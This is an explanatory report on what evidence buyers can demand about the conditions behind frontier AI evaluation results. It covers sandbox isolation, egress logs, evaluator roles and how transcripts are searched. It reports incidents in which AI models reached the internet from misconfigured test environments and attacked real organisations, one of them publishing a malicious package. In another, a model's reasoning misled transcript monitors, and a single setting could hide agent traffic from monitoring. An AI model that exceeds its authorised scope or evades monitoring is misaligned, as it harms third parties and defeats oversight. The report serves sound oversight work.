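# Evidence buyers can demand about the conditions behind AI evaluation results

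## What a published evaluation result leaves out

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a task and scores what it does according to a rule. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Before releasing one, its developer evaluates it or has outside organisations do so. The developer publishes results in a system card, a report issued with the model. A typical entry might be the percentage of hacking exercises the model completed. Organisations thinking of buying access to the model read these results to judge what it can do and how far they can trust it.

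Published results rarely include enough detail to reconstruct the test. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said that no standard governs what evaluation reports include, and NPR writes that the detail in system cards "can be scant". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information seldom covers the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

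*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in October 2026, reports that an incident in the institute's own testing was one of several across the sector in which AI agents took actions their operators had not intended. These incidents give buyers a practical reason to ask whether a test environment that a vendor describes as isolated really was.

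### From a run to a published number

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a capture-the-flag hacking exercise works. The model receives a fictional scenario and a prompt saying that a piece of secret information, the "flag", is on another machine on the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag, and the exercise doesn't prescribe a method.

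A run is one attempt at one exercise, from first prompt to final score. Cybench, the benchmark Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations with in February 2025, has 40 exercises, and evaluators normally make several runs of each because a model's output varies between attempts. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, reports at least thousands of simulations across several models before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Nobody reads the records of all these runs line by line.

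The evaluator is whoever designs, hosts, runs or scores the evaluation. Several organisations can share the role. For example, a security company might build the exercise and host the machines while the developer supplies the model and writes the prompt.

The harness is the software that connects the model to the exercise. It passes on the instructions, runs the model's commands, enforces limits and records what happens. However, publications use the term differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, from the agent harness, which lets a model act through tools. The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) uses the term more broadly to include monitoring, controls and supporting infrastructure. Two vendors who claim to have used "the same harness" may therefore mean different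 things.

The machine the model works from and the machine it attacks both sit inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep activity inside it from reaching other systems. Some egress, or network traffic leaving the sandbox, is usually necessary because the model itself runs on other computers. By default, the rules for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allow one outside connection, to the interface through which software sends requests to the model. "No internet access" therefore tends to mean "no egress except to permitted destinations", so the list of exceptions matters a great deal. The effective network policy is the set of connections the environment actually allowed, regardless of its design or the wording of the prompt.

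The safeguard configuration is the set of protections active on the tested model. In the runs that Anthropic reviewed, the model had its safety training but lacked the public product's monitoring and classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs for misuse). Anthropic explains that such evaluations are meant to measure what the underlying model can do. That is sensible, but the score then doesn't describe the product a buyer will use. The public version may still block most hacking requests even if the model scored high on hacking with classifiers off, while a low score with classifiers on may show only that the classifiers worked.

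At the end of the run a grader, in this case probably a few lines of code, checks whether the model submitted the right flag. Then someone has to turn many runs into one number, and there is more than one legitimate way to do it. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, from pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. If a model succeeds in 75% of its runs at a task and the runs are independent, then for three attempts

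- pass@3 = 1 − (0.25)³ ≈ 98%
- pass^3 = (0.75)³ ≈ 42%

If an AI system succeeds on 75% of independent attempts at a task, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. A developer could truthfully publish any of these figures. The 98% is more relevant to someone worried about attackers, who can try again until they succeed, while the 42% is more relevant to someone who wants a dependable assistant.

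Good practice is to publish a confidence interval with the score. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The interval shows how far the score might move with a different set of similar questions, but it does not account for faults in the test conditions. If the model had looked up 12 of its 83 correct answers online, a reader of the system card would have no way to notice. The model might have answered some of those 12 correctly unaided, so its proper score would be somewhere between 71% and 83%, and the bottom of that range is outside the published interval.

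A published result may also leave out which model versions the evaluator tested and which one produced the reported scores. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether the evaluator tested earlier versions without reporting the results, and whether the reported scores come from a version other than the released one. In the second case, the scores can be accurate for a model that buyers cannot buy.

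### Why isolation matters to a buyer

Isolation bears on the score itself and, separately, on how far to believe the evaluator about everything else.

A connected model may find answers outside the test. The grader in the hacking exercise compares one string of characters with another, so a flag copied from a published solution earns the same mark as one won by breaking in. The score then no longer measures hacking skill, so it lacks what ISED's guidance calls construct validity, which means that a metric measures what it claims to measure. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) notes that an overly permissive allowlist (a list of destinations that a network lets through) enabled Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 to fetch benchmark answers from the code-hosting site GitHub. A connection can also lower a score, because a model that mistakes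 an outside system for its target and spends its run there may fail an exercise it could have solved.

An evaluation can legitimately allow internet access. Irregular argues that realistic cyber evaluations sometimes need controlled access, since real attackers use the internet too. A test with a declared connection measures what a model can do with the internet, which is useful to know. The problem is when the published description differs from the network policy actually in force.

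An unnoticed connection also damages the evaluator's credibility, even if no model used it and every score is correct, because it shows that the evaluator did not know its own test conditions. In the case Anthropic disclosed, neither the developer nor its evaluation partner knew the connection was open until a later review. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. If the same people relied on the same set-up notes to state which safeguards were off and which model version they tested, buyers have less reason to trust those statements too.

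When an evaluator discloses an error such as a misconfigured firewall, how much a buyer should doubt its other statements depends on where each one came from. The error is no reason to doubt a model version copied automatically from the developer's server logs, but it is a reason to doubt a safeguard setting that an engineer recalled from the planning document. Marking down only the evaluators who have disclosed a problem would also be a mistake, because they found theirs by looking, while an evaluator with nothing to disclose may have had a sealed sandbox or may never have checked.

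### Buyers and evaluation customers

A buyer here is an organisation that purchases access to a frontier model under a contract with the developer or with a cloud company that resells the model. An evaluation customer purchases a test of a model under a contract with the evaluator. Irregular describes the AI developers it works for as its customers, so for many figures in a system card the evaluation customer is the developer. If a bank hires a security firm to attack the bank's AI assistant, the bank is also an evaluation customer, and it may be a buyer of the underlying model too.

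SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that evaluation customers require a dated record of every run and require the evaluator to tell them about faults discovered later. These customers can write both requirements into the agreement before testing starts, but a buyer usually arrives after the tests are over, has no agreement with the evaluator, and can obtain only what somebody chose to keep.

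A buyer cannot simply ask the evaluator for what a published result leaves out. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by the news agency, that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues add that the terms of such contracts are rarely public, so a buyer may not learn whether an evaluator is silent because of a restriction or because it has nothing to report. In most cases the buyer has to get the evidence through the developer. EDRM suggests asking which evaluators test the model, what network boundaries govern the tests and how the contracts allocate responsibility.

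### Five steps of evidence

Answers to such questions vary in strength, so it helps to rank them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of whole companies, and in January 2026 they judged the upper two not yet feasible. The levels separate error from deception. Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, and only the highest level aims to rule out material deception by the company. The same distinction can rank single pieces of evidence, and the table applies it to the claim that the sandbox had no internet access. "Vendor" means whichever organisation supplies the evidence, developer or evaluator.

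| Step | Kind of evidence | What the buyer would hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bare statement | A sentence in a system card, contract or email |
| 2 | A document describing the intended set-up | A network diagram or the planned list of permitted destinations |
| 3 | A record made during the run | An egress record: a log of outbound connections, permitted or blocked, with times, destinations and the run behind each |
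| 4 | A test of the set-up by someone | The result of an isolation test, in which a person or program tried to connect out of the sandbox |
| 5 | A proof or repetition that does not depend on the vendor | An attestation (a signed statement, checkable by cryptography, of what code or data an environment loaded), or an outsider's own repeat of the evaluation |

When a buyer has only a statement about the test conditions, anyone in the chain that produced it could be mistaken or lying. The person who writes the system card often repeats what an engineer at another company believed. Putting the statement into a contract raises the penalty for lying, but it does not make the author better informed. SC Media makes this point about the representation that "the environment is isolated," saying that a customer needs evidence that still holds up if the representation proves false. A prompt telling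 the model that it has no internet access is also only a statement, and does not close a connection.

A design document may accurately describe the plan even if the people who built the environment did something else. This kind of honest error is the main worry. A vendor could also knowingly produce a document that nobody followed, although a specific false document is easier to detect than a vague false sentence.

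A record that software writes during the run depends less on people's memory and intentions. The software can still miss a route out of the sandbox that it wasn't set up to monitor, or attach traffic to the wrong run. Whoever keeps the record can also delete entries, alter them or hand over only the harmless ones. A run record is a dated entry that links a run to its model version, harness version, effective network policy, safeguard configuration and retained logs. It makes selective disclosure harder because a missing log leaves a visible gap.

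Someone who tests the sandbox may miss a way out, or may test an environment that differs from the one used for the runs. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against a similar mistake, treating a staging configuration as a stand-in for the system actually in use. A vendor that does the testing can misreport the result, and it can also give an outside tester a specially prepared sandbox. A test also shows only what the sandbox blocked at the time, so a good record of the run may be more useful to a buyer than a hurried test the week before. The steps are ranked by how much a buyer must take on trust, and a higher step does not make the lower ones redundant.

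At the fifth step the vendor's honesty matters much less. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes evaluations inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer where the operator cannot replace the code it promised to run. The vendor can then no longer lie about which code ran, but the buyer has to trust the hardware maker, and the approved code may contain an undetected error. An outsider who repeats the evaluation does not have to rely on the vendor's account, at least if the vendor supplies the same model, but can make their own mistakes. A repetition also shows what the model does now, in the outsider's sandbox, so a test in October will not reveal that the original sandbox was open for one afternoon in April.

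## Who ran the evaluation, and on what terms

When a system card mentions a "third-party evaluation", the outside organisation may have designed the tasks, supplied the machines, or only commented on the developer's own report. A buyer needs to know which, because an organisation can vouch only for the parts of an evaluation that it controlled.

### Seven roles in one evaluation

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates design authority (the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how) from infrastructure authority (control over the computers, data, money and model access it needs). One of its examples is a 2025 joint exercise among national AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and shared the credit for the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led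 the main testing, and no document records Kenya running a model. The published record gives no reason to think that Kenya's staff knew the state of the sandbox, though someone who saw Kenyan names on the report might assume they did.

An outside organisation named in an evaluation may also have run no tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check how a developer did its own tests and whether its conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply different methods. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers working this way can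 spot a bad argument, but they are unlikely to discover an open network connection that the developer didn't know about.

The table divides an evaluation into seven roles and gives the usual holder of each under four common arrangements. Individual agreements may differ.

| Role | Developer alone | Developer using a partner's environment | Outside evaluator on its own systems | Government institute |
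|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed the tasks | Developer | Partner | Evaluator | Institute |
| Hosted the environment | Developer | Partner, or developer using the partner's build | Evaluator | Institute |
| Ran the model | Developer | Developer | Evaluator, through the developer's interface | Institute, through the developer's interface |
| Scored the runs | Developer | Developer, often with the partner's grader | Evaluator | Institute |
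| Wrote the report | Developer | Developer | Evaluator, though the system card may carry only a summary | Institute, though the system card may carry only a summary |
| Paid | Developer | Developer, which pays the partner | Developer, donors or both | Government |
| Could veto publication | Developer | Developer | Depends on the contract; sometimes the developer | Depends on the access agreement |

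An evaluation run in a partner's environment is the easiest kind to misread. A developer can fairly call it external because another company built the test, or internal because its own staff ran the model. A government institute usually fills more of the roles itself. For example, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that the institute designs and runs its own evaluations. The developer still supplies the model, so an evaluator using the developer's interface depends on the developer to say which version answered.

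### Why the evaluator's name is evidence

Suppose two developers each publish a low hacking score for a new model. If they used separate evaluators, and each evaluator independently had a 10% chance of a faulty environment, the chance that faults affected both scores is 1%, compared with 10% if both developers used the same environment. A buyer who doesn't know the evaluator was the same will put too much weight on the agreement between the two scores.

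A mistake by one partner can affect evaluations of several models. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its models attacked real organisations from test environments that a misconfiguration had left open to the internet. The incidents involved seven runs across four Claude models, the earliest in January 2026, and the same partner built all the evaluations. Anthropic regularly ran these evaluations before releases, so a buyer comparing the hacking scores of successive Claude models may be comparing figures that share a fault.

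Anthropic's summary refers to "the same third-party partner" without naming it. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* identifies the partner as Irregular and reports that it built all four evaluations.

The evidence linking Irregular to incidents at other developers is much weaker. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list the incidents at Anthropic alongside one at OpenAI and one at Meta. They say the OpenAI incident happened in internal testing, where models exploited a vulnerability in their sandbox rather than a connection left open by mistake. The Meta incident looks more like Anthropic's, because a misconfigured environment let a model reach the internet and compromise another company's systems. However, they name no outside evaluator for either incident, and they list no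 incident at Google. A similar failure is not enough to show that Irregular built the environment, so a buyer of an OpenAI, Meta or Google model should ask the developer whether Irregular built or hosted any of the published evaluations.

Confirming which company ran an evaluation only helps the buyer decide what to check next. Two evaluations from one company may run on separate machines with separate firewall rules, in which case a fault in one doesn't affect the other's scores. The buyer can then ask whether the two environments came from the same template, and whether anyone has checked the second since discovering the fault in the first.

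According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. This let METR look for similar problems across companies, which a developer can't easily do alone. But a flaw in METR's method could affect its findings about all four.

### How much access the evaluator had

An evaluator can control most of the roles and still reach a weak result if the developer gave it little access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how long the evaluator has. It defines three levels of access, each of which includes the one before it.

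| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning; test versions without safety training; switch classifiers on or off | System prompt, safeguards in place, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data; see the probabilities behind its outputs | Detailed description of the developer's evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
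| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect the computations inside the model | Full internal evaluation reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Evaluations fell short of this when the taxonomy appeared in January 2026. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, too little time even for AL1. Outsiders had not yet tried white-box testing on closed models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they based the levels on public information and their own reading of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which leaves room for disagreement.

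Evaluators with three weeks or less of access to a model usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. If the model fails a hacking exercise in a one-week evaluation, a better-prepared evaluator might have got it to succeed, so the low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. Short access hardly matters if the model succeeds without outside help. A buyer should therefore ask about access most insistently when a developer cites an outside evaluation as reassurance.

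The levels mostly describe access to the model, so a buyer can learn little from them about whether the evaluator's own sandbox was sound. For example, an evaluator with AL3 access could still run its tests on a misconfigured network.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for third-party evaluators, proposed minimum conditions in its 2025 standard, AEF-1. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator must be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and must have enough computing power for exploratory testing and enough time for a thorough assessment. The evaluator must also control the scope of the evaluation, the methods and the presentation of the results. Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1 also recommends sharing system prompts, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant.

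A buyer can ask factual questions about these conditions, such as who chose the tasks and who could change the text of the report. SecureBio, an evaluator that follows AEF-1, does not let developers redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. It does withhold hazardous information and protected intellectual property, but it states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic, and embedded evaluators

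After the incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR may read transcripts from outside the incident period and question Anthropic employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

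The wider range of transcripts is especially valuable because an investigator who sees only the known incidents cannot tell whether the developer missed others. Anthropic had missed one, as its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent's search and overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found the fourth incident among them. The investigation therefore led to a correction of the public record before METR published anything about it.

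METR did not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early November 2026. The reviews it published on October 20 and November 5 concern Anthropic's August Risk Report, so a buyer shouldn't accept them as the outcome of the investigation.

The two reviews show how much publication terms can vary between the same two organisations. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. For the November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. The November terms are better for a reader because, under a veto, the public sees only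 the reviews that the developer allowed, and cannot tell from a published review whether others were blocked.

Some of these engagements use embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments describes two early cases. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's traffic so that the monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

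In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident on site. OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six at the evaluators' request, but the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A buyer who hears that an evaluator was "embedded" should therefore ask how long the visit lasted and what the evaluator could access.

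The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's commitment includes ongoing access, desks and company laptops. Jurkovic and colleagues cite a later Anthropic announcement on independent evaluators and expect different terms to govern future work. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They warn that developers may commission one-off reviews when they expect good news. However, evaluators who stay for a long time may grow close to the people whose work they assess.

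### Does independence make a result trustworthy?

An independent evaluator has less reason to slant its findings, but few evaluators are completely independent. A fee from the developer is the most obvious conflict of interest, and there is no easy alternative. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic funding unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. Evaluators would then depend less on money from the developer whose model they are assessing, although the industry would still be paying for its own scrutiny.

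Evaluators who take no fee still depend on developers for access. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research arguing that people who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedded work, cited by Charnock and colleagues, address part of the problem. Under these conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome.

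Some evaluators report these constraints themselves. The October review discloses at the top that Anthropic had a veto and that METR made minor changes after the company's feedback. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, but readers can take the conflict into account. Evaluators that depend on a developer don't always agree with it. Although METR (2026) relied on Anthropic for non-public material, it concluded in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

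However, an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still misconfigure a firewall. An outside company supplied the environments in Anthropic's incidents, and the UK institute had an incident in its own testing despite its public funding. An evaluator that sells tests may also have a reason to keep quiet about a fault, since it could lose customers by admitting one.

Independence therefore matters most where a result depends on judgements, such as whether the evidence supports a claim of low risk or whether to publish an awkward finding. It matters much less for establishing whether a sandbox was closed, where a developer that kept an egress record and tested its sandbox may offer better evidence than an independent evaluator that did neither.

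### What a sufficient answer contains

A sufficient answer names the organisation behind each role for each important result, and gives the terms on which it worked. For a hacking score, a developer might write:

> Company A designed the tasks and hosted the sandbox. Our staff ran the model from 2 to 13 March, and Company A's script scored the runs. We paid Company A a fixed fee. Company A had ten business days with the model and could switch off the classifiers. We wrote the report. Company A could also publish its own account. We could redact confidential details from that account, but not findings, and we redacted nothing. Company A uses the same environment template for other developers.

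This doesn't establish that the sandbox was closed. But if Company A later discloses a fault, the buyer knows at once which score to question and whom to ask. The answer should also include the evaluation's purpose, since ISED advises evaluators to explain why they developed an evaluation and which risks or opportunities it tests for. A phrase such as "a leading external security firm" gives the buyer almost none of this information.

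It can be fair to withhold a name for a time. Naming an evaluator whose environment has an unrepaired weakness could direct attackers to it, and an organisation that a model has attacked should hear about it before the public does. Legal exposure may also justify a short delay. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a criminal complaint from a victim would oblige prosecutors to investigate. Individual testers' names can stay private for longer because buyers rarely need them.

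Hazardous test content is a weaker reason to withhold an evaluator's name, since SecureBio withholds such material but publishes under its own name. Embarrassment to the evaluator or the developer does not justify withholding it. A developer that withholds the name can still describe the roles, say whether the evaluator has found a fault in any related environment, and give a date by which it will reveal the name or review the decision. It can also give the name to the buyer in confidence.

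## Records of network traffic

The organisation that hosted the sandbox should be able to produce an egress record (a log of outbound connections). It usually combines logs from different equipment, so a buyer who asks for "the network logs" may receive only one of them.

### How a connection leaves a trace

When a model in a hacking exercise tries to download a file from a website, its machine first sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that looks up the site's numeric address. The machine then tries to connect to that address through a firewall, which allows or blocks the connection based on a list of rules. Some operators also route web traffic through a proxy, a server that requests pages for the machine.

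| Part of the record | Where it comes from | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall policy | The firewall, or the network settings of a cloud provider | The rules in force and the time of each change | Whether anything connected |
| Name-lookup log | The resolver | Time, the machine that asked, the name and the answer | Connections made straight to a numeric address |
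| Connection log | The firewall or another gateway | Time, source, destination address, allowed or blocked, amount of data | Usually the site's name, and always the content |
| Proxy log | The proxy | The site's name and, if the proxy decrypts traffic, the full web address and content | Traffic that goes around the proxy |

Comparing connections with domain name lookups can expose gaps. A connection with no matching lookup may mean that the model used a numeric address directly, or that its machine used a resolver nobody was logging. A machine can also hide small amounts of data in the names it looks up, so a sandbox that blocks all web traffic but still passes lookups to the outside is not completely closed.

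These logs identify machines rather than runs. Many runs may share one outgoing address, and an operator may reuse an address as soon as a run ends. The operator therefore has to record which run used which machine, and when. Without that record, a buyer might learn that something connected to GitHub on a particular afternoon, but not which run's score the connection may have affected.

### Why the log should be outside the sandbox

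A model in a hacking exercise often controls the machine it starts on, and its task is to take control of others. It could alter or delete any log stored on those machines, perhaps only while clearing files it no longer needed. The operator can also lose these logs because many harnesses delete the sandbox's machines when a run ends. A log on a gateway outside the sandbox avoids both problems and covers every machine whose traffic passes through the gateway.

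The wider coverage could have mattered in one of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet around the 30th of its 1,881 actions, using credentials it found inside the exercise. A log covering only the model's starting machine might have shown only ordinary traffic to another part of the exercise.

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in any of the incidents, so logs inside the sandbox may well have been accurate, but an investigator has to establish that before relying on them.

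Transcripts are a poor substitute for network logs. A transcript contains the model's commands, their output and the model's written reasoning, but a program that the model starts can connect to the internet without printing anything. The reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read transcripts after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. A firewall log would contain the same connections whatever the model wrote.

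### Intended and effective policy

The intended network policy is the list of connections the designers meant to allow. The effective policy, meaning the connections that are actually possible, can differ from it even if nobody changes the plan. An engineer may write the right rules but never apply them to a new environment, or may leave a second route around the firewall. A permitted server may also forward requests to the rest of the internet.

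Both developers and their outside partners make these mistakes. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised outside systems.

To learn which rules a firewall is enforcing, a buyer needs an export from the running firewall, not the configuration file an engineer meant to load. The log of allowed connections shows what traffic those rules let through. An isolation test can also check routes that no evaluation run used.

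What the network policy allows can also differ from what the operator has authorised the model to do. In the UK AISI incident, the institute deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, but authorised them to attack only the simulated networks. EDRM warns against confusing such out-of-scope behaviour with a sandbox escape. In such cases, the effective policy can match the plan exactly even though the model does things nobody authorised.

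### An open connection, January to July 2026

In the incidents in Irregular's environments, the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed between the first known incident in January and July 23, when Anthropic began reviewing transcripts. It did so because OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its own models had broken out of a test environment.

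Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and four runs attacked the organisation behind it. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected the activity.

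Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a slightly different account in November. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that he told Bloomberg the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, that Irregular corrected the error the same day, and that time pressure had played a part. The two accounts are compatible if each company assumed the other had closed the connection. A dated export of the firewall rules would show which rules were in force, but not who was supposed to check them.

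Some network logs apparently existed, since Anthropic writes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and looked at it only after an unrelated event. The firm concludes that keeping logs is a control only if somebody reviews them or an alert draws attention to them. A buyer should therefore ask whether an egress record exists and who looked at it during the evaluation.

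### Was the fault hard to detect?

Irregular argues in its August account that logs from hacking evaluations are hard to monitor. The logs are enormous and full of attacks the model is supposed to make, so existing tools flag legitimate activity as suspicious. The company adds that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

This is a good explanation of why nobody spotted the attacks, but a weaker one of why nobody spotted the open connection. If an environment should have no internet access, an alarm only needs to go off when a machine connects to a public address outside a short list of exceptions, so it doesn't have to distinguish legitimate attacks from harmful ones. In the Mythos 5 run, the model first reached the internet more than 1,300 actions before it published the package, which would have left plenty of time to stop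 it.

The argument is stronger for evaluations that deliberately allow internet access, where most outside connections are legitimate, but monitoring can help there too. OpenAI (2026) reports that UK AISI began its evaluation on July 25, that security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and that the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detection. This is only one case, and the unusual transfers may have been easier to notice than a short visit to a website.

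Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic reported in July that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may mean only the exercise with the matching company name, which is the main subject of its post, but then it hasn't explained how the other environments came to be open. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. A buyer can't calculate the total from the rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000, because Irregular did not publish the number of simulations.

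There is also little public evidence about the repair. Irregular says it has fixed the issues, but CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* found few details in the post. Semafor reports that the company has cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Irregular also promised a white paper on best practice, but EconoTimes reported on November 3 that the company had not announced a publication date. A buyer who needs to know how Irregular's environments now work will have to ask for the current firewall rules.

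The same fault affected other developers' evaluations. OpenAI names Irregular as the evaluator in a July case separate from its internal Hugging Face incident, and The Record reports that Meta also had an incident during testing by Irregular. EconoTimes cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google confirmed another in May. The evidence linking Irregular to other developers' incidents is therefore much stronger than Charnock and colleagues' list suggests.

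### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic had to search its transcripts repeatedly to establish what had happened.

| Search | Transcripts covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | Search by an AI agent | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | A set with internet access that the July search had missed | Further scan | A fourth incident, in one run from January |
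| After the fourth incident | About 481 million, including many non-cyber evaluations and training environments | Automated scan for signs of internet access, then review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

The third search first tried to reconstruct network activity from text by looking for items such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It escalated about 2% of the transcripts to the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again, so the method can detect cases of this kind. But Anthropic already knew about those four when it designed the search, so finding them doesn't establish how many cases the method misses.

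With connection logs, an investigator could have listed every environment with allowed traffic to a public address and read transcripts only from those, instead of coming across a missing set by chance.

The review continued into the autumn and moved on to less serious cases. According to Anthropic's October report, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), the company extended its scanning to tests that deliberately gave models internet access, looking for models that had interacted with real websites in unintended ways. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes one case in which a model submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's statement that it found no other cases of similar severity does not mean that there were no other unintended connections.

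### Why a sample of transcripts is weak evidence

A vendor might offer a buyer a random sample of transcripts instead of network records. Anthropic took a similar approach before the incidents, monitoring some high-risk evaluations but generally running automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the evaluations.

Serious incidents were so rare that a sample would probably have missed them. If someone picks *n* runs at random from 141,006, the chance of missing any particular run is 1 − *n*/141,006. The chance of catching at least one of the six affected runs is therefore approximately

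1 − (1 − *n*/141,006)⁶

- For a sample of 1,000 runs, this is about 4%.
- For a sample of 55,000 runs, it is about 95%.

A buyer who read 1,000 transcripts and found no such incidents would have learned almost nothing about whether any had occurred. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected run, the buyer would have to read about 39% of all the transcripts.

Even the larger sample would probably have missed at least one of the three incidents. Four of the six runs belonged to the same incident, and the other two incidents had one run each. A sample of 55,000 would have had a 39% chance of including the Mythos 5 run and about a 13% chance of including runs from all three incidents.

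These figures also hold only if readers recognise every affected run they read, which is optimistic because a transcript may cover a day's work and contain hundreds of legitimate attacks. If readers recognised only half of the affected runs they read, a sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of revealing an incident, and a 95% chance would require about 110,000 runs.

No sample of the 141,006 runs could have revealed the fourth incident, because the January run was not among them. The vendor chooses which runs to sample from, so a buyer should ask how it drew up that list. If the vendor includes only runs from environments it believes were connected, it will leave out runs from environments that were connected without its knowledge.

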